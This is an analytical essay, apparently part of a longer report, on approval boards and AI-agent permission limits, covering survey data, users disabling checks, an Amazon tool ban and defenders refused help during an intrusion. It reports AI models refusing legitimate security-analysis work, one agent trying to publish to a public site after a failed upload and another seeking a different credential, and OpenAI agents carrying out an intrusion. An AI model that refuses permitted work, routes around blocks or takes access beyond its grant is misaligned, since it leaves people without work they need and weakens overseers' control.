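The figure of 2.6 is weaker evidence than it looks, because part of the association is built into the measure. DORA grouped teams by how often they release, how long a change takes to reach users, how often releases fail and how long repairs take. Waiting for a board almost by definition lengthens the time a change takes to reach users. The result on failed changes is more informative, because the board exists to prevent failures.

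DORA's warning that more approvals make matters worse may be right, but its survey can't establish it. Everyone answered at one point in time, so the survey can't show whether approvals or poor performance came first. DORA observes that companies often add approvals after bad releases, which would produce the same pattern even if the approvals did no harm. It controlled for industry, company size and experience, but these don't account for differences in risk between systems at the same company, such as a small bank's payment system and its staff newsletter. DORA also recruited people through email lists, social media and its contacts, and acknowledges that this probably favoured organisations familiar with the fast-release methods it recommends.

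Earlier surveys gave a similar result. According to Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*, the 2018 book *Accelerate* used data from 2014 to 2017 and found that outside approval correlated with slower delivery but not with the change fail rate. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes the book's conclusion that such approval is "worse than having no change approval process at all". The repeated result is less likely to be due to chance, but surveys of the same kind share the same weaknesses.

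High Scalability's *The Swedbank Outage shows that Change Controls don't work* (2023) describes a study by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority of about a million changes. Review boards approved more than 90% of the major ones, and some firms rejected none in 2019. A board may still deter people from submitting bad proposals, and most changes may deserve approval. But a board that rejects nothing for a year should be able to show that it improved some of the changes.

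DORA still recommends that a colleague on the same team review each change while the work is under way, with automated tests to catch faults early. It also suggests fixed thresholds. For example, software could reject any change that would raise computing costs above a set amount, even if a colleague has approved it. This hard limit lets a team release any change below the threshold without going to a board.

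Some of the delay may come from confusion about the rules rather than their strictness. Respondents who clearly understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times more likely to be in the top group. This is another correlation, but explaining the rules takes little effort.

### More code, the same reviewers

AI tools make approval delays worse because they speed up writing code without speeding up its review. Suppose a company's reviewers can approve 20 changes a day and its developers used to submit 18. With agents, the developers submit 25. The queue grows by five a day, so after 20 working days it contains 100 changes, and each new one waits five working days.

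Review requirements may already be holding up AI-generated code. Opsera (2026), which sells software delivery tools, analysed data from more than 250,000 developers and reports that AI-generated changes wait 4.6 times longer for review than those written by people. The same press release gives a possible reason for caution: AI-assisted code had 15% to 18% more security vulnerabilities per line. Careful review might find these vulnerabilities, but a longer wait for review doesn't help to find them. DORA's 2026 study of the returns on AI coding tools also identifies testing and change approval as bottlenecks, according to @IT's *「生成AIは失敗だった？」 コーディング／開発現場で生産性が下がる3つの理由* (2026).

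Speed without enough control also causes problems. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), based partly on a survey from June and July 2025, found that AI increased the amount of software teams delivered but often made it less stable (summarised by Harvey, 2025, in *DORA 2025*). Google Cloud (2025) adds that more changes lead to instability where automated testing, version control and fast feedback are weak, while teams with slow processes see little or no benefit from AI. If that is right, a company should keep its approval board until it has good tests to replace it.

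Suppliers' figures suggest that lighter checks can save time. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than it did under the old default of asking for permission. Anthropic says people who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, among business customers that have adopted it. Those users may have been more productive to begin with, and the number of changes is a poor measure of their value.

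### Rules that allow almost anything

Claude Code lets users write rules that allow particular shell commands to run without a permission prompt. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had written such a rule in June 2026. Five percent had a rule that allowed every shell command, and another 43% had one that allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. If both figures are shares of all users, as they appear to be, about 97% of the people who wrote a rule had allowed almost anything.

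About 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks off. The share of users with a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week.

A narrower rule could, for example, allow only the project's own tests, but whoever writes it has to predict which commands the agent will need. An engineering manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, told Vorwerck that maintaining lists of approved commands was tedious and that combined commands kept getting rejected. Allowing all of Python takes one line and ends most of the interruptions.

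These figures don't show people's motives. Many users may have approval fatigue, but others may run Claude on an isolated machine with nothing valuable on it, where turning off the prompts is sensible. Someone who turned them off once for a five-minute experiment counts towards the 62%. A small number of heavy users could account for most of the sessions that began without checks. The figures also don't show whether people with broad rules had more accidents. Anthropic published the figures in an announcement promoting auto mode as the replacement for prompts.

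Customer accounts provide a little evidence about why people might bypass checks. Anthropic says fatigue was pushing engineers at Gusto towards bypassing them entirely, and one engineer there told Vorwerck that he wanted the hands-off pace of a session without checks. Anthropic selected these customers, so their reasons may not be typical.

A strict limit protects only the sessions in which people leave it on. Suppose a strict limit stops 80% of dangerous actions, but people switch it off in a quarter of sessions. If those sessions are no more dangerous than others, it stops 60% of all dangerous actions. A milder limit that stops 70%, but that people switch off in only 5% of sessions, stops 66.5%. The gap widens if people switch off the strict limit mainly for long, unattended jobs. If half of all dangerous actions occur in those sessions, the strict limit stops only 40%.

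Agents find workarounds too. When an upload to an internal drive failed at Anthropic, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and auto mode blocked it. The upload may not have failed because of a limit, but an agent could respond to a limit the same way. The PocketOS agent looked for another token after it had trouble with its own credentials. Before a company blocks the usual route to a goal, it should check which other routes the agent could take.

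A workaround can also suggest a better limit. Nuro considered it too dangerous to let its engineers skip permission checks, but the engineers hated approving every command. Before auto mode existed, one of them began building a tool that had a small model approve the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person on Slack. The company's strict rule had left out this option between asking about everything and asking about nothing.

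### A ban at Amazon

Companies sometimes prohibit a tool completely. By February 2026, some Amazon engineers were complaining that the company's restrictions on Claude Code disrupted and slowed their work, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Engineers Revolt Over AI Tool Restrictions* (2026). Futurism's *Kiro Dreams of AI Sushi* reports that some also found it awkward to promote Claude Code to Amazon's cloud customers when they couldn't use it at work. Amazon relented in May and allowed both Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, though it said 83% of its engineers used its own tool, Kiro.

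The Amazon case is weak evidence about safety limits because, as Orosz (2026) explains in *The Pulse*, Amazon's aim was to improve Kiro. The engineers' complaints also don't show that anyone used the banned tools in secret. A ban could lead to secret use, since an engineer can copy code to a personal laptop, where the company has no log, no sandbox and no control over the agent's access. Staff who did this would have good reason to keep quiet, so a company would learn more from its network records than from asking them.

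### Refused in the middle of an attack

The clearest case of a limit blocking legitimate work comes from Hugging Face's response to the intrusion by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff tried to analyse their logs with leading commercial models, which required submitting large numbers of real attack commands and pieces of malicious code. The suppliers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. In a later report quoted by Fortune (2026), the company named the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and said they "refused a large part of that work".

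Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days, so the refusals may not have delayed it much. A hospital or a car-rental company in the same position might have nobody who could set up a large model during an attack.

OpenAI had turned off some safeguards for the test that led to the intrusion, so the attacking agents worked under fewer restrictions than the people defending against them. Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune (2026) that with open models his staff could work "without asking anyone's permission". His company hosts open models and opposes policies that would restrict them, so he has an interest in that conclusion. His account of the refusals is still plausible, since the same commands appear in an attack and in its investigation.

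Suppliers can't tell a security team's request from an attacker's by reading it more carefully, because the difference lies in who is asking and why. They could verify security teams and give them a version with fewer restrictions. They would have to do this before an incident and watch for stolen accounts.

### The failures nobody reports

Cases of overly tight limits are hard to find. Customers complain and journalists call when an agent deletes a database, but nothing breaks when a limit stops an agent from doing something useful. A company that withdraws an agent because it kept getting stuck also has little reason to announce it. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports of agents misusing files, but nobody has published a comparable collection of agents that were too restricted to be worth using.

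A count of published incidents will therefore make tight limits look better than they are. The same bias affects managers, who may lose their jobs over a deletion but will rarely hear about a customer who gave up waiting for a refund.

Suppliers' marketing has the opposite bias. Firms that sell less intrusive controls have an incentive to publicise how much people hate the current ones, and much of the evidence on workarounds and waiting comes from these firms.

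### When false blocks are worth accepting

A tight limit can still be right if the harm it prevents is large and irreversible. False blocks are worth accepting when their total cost doesn't exceed the harm they help prevent. If wrongly holding an email costs the shop $2 and disclosing a customer's history does $5,000 of harm, the shop could hold up to 2,500 harmless emails to stop one disclosure. If a false block on a refund also costs $2, the shop could accept only 20 of them to stop a $40 mistaken refund.

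Even Parallax's strictest setting could pass this test. If staff checked each of the 34,000 false blocks for $3, stopping one more attack would cost about $100,000. That is far too much to protect a $450 refund, but less than the loss of a $500,000 live database. As with the first stage of auto mode, the strictest check makes most sense for a few catastrophic actions. The review rules Amazon reportedly adopted after its outages can be justified in a similar way, because they cover only its critical systems.

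AI suppliers could use the same reasoning to defend their limits in the Hugging Face case. A model that helps one defender might also help an attacker who breaks into a hundred companies, and the supplier can't undo a break-in. But the supplier sets the limit, while the defender suffers when the model refuses to help, so the supplier may tolerate more false blocks than it should.

A tighter limit is justified only if it stops more harm and people don't respond by turning the check off. An approval board that delays every release without reducing failures has no benefit that makes up for the delays, however serious a failure would be.

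### Signs that a limit is too tight

A company can check its own records for signs that its limits are too tight. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* suggests measuring how long changes wait for approval and what share of low-, medium- and high-risk changes need it. Both measures would also work for an agent's actions. Each sign below also has a more benign explanation, so one sign alone isn't enough reason to loosen a limit.

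| Possible sign | What to measure | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Most blocks are mistakes | Share of a sample of blocked actions that staff would have allowed | Danger is rare, so even a good check makes mostly false blocks |
| Work sits in a queue | Median and longest waits, by level of risk | Too few reviewers |
| Harmless work needs approval as often as risky work | Share of actions escalated at each level of risk | Inaccurate risk ratings |
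| Reviewers refuse almost nothing | Refusal rate, and share of planted errors caught | Reviewers aren't reading the requests |
| People avoid the limit | Broad permission rules, sessions without checks, refunds just below the cap | Work on isolated machines, or ordinary refunds that happen to be that size |
| The agent often gives up | Tasks abandoned after a block | The agent couldn't have finished anyway |

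Combining the measures can rule out some of these explanations. If reviewers catch most planted errors but approve every real request under a particular rule for months, the rule is probably too strict.

Trends are useful too. If the share of sessions without checks rises from 10% to 25% in three months, the company should find out what changed, even if it doesn't know what the right share is.

The company can test whether a looser limit would be better by applying it to past cases. Suppose a rule blocked 900 actions last month and a proposed replacement would have allowed 700 of them. Staff could carefully check a random 300 of the 700. If they found that none would have caused harm, the company could be 95% confident that less than 1% of the 700 would have.

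The company can then run a live trial where it can afford the losses. The shop could raise the cap to $750 for a randomly chosen half of its customers, keep it at $500 for the rest, and compare wrong payments, waiting times and abandoned requests. Random assignment would avoid the main weakness of DORA's surveys, because the shop would know that it hadn't set the cap in response to earlier trouble. It shouldn't run the same trial with emails that contain account histories, because the customers given the looser limit would bear the harm.
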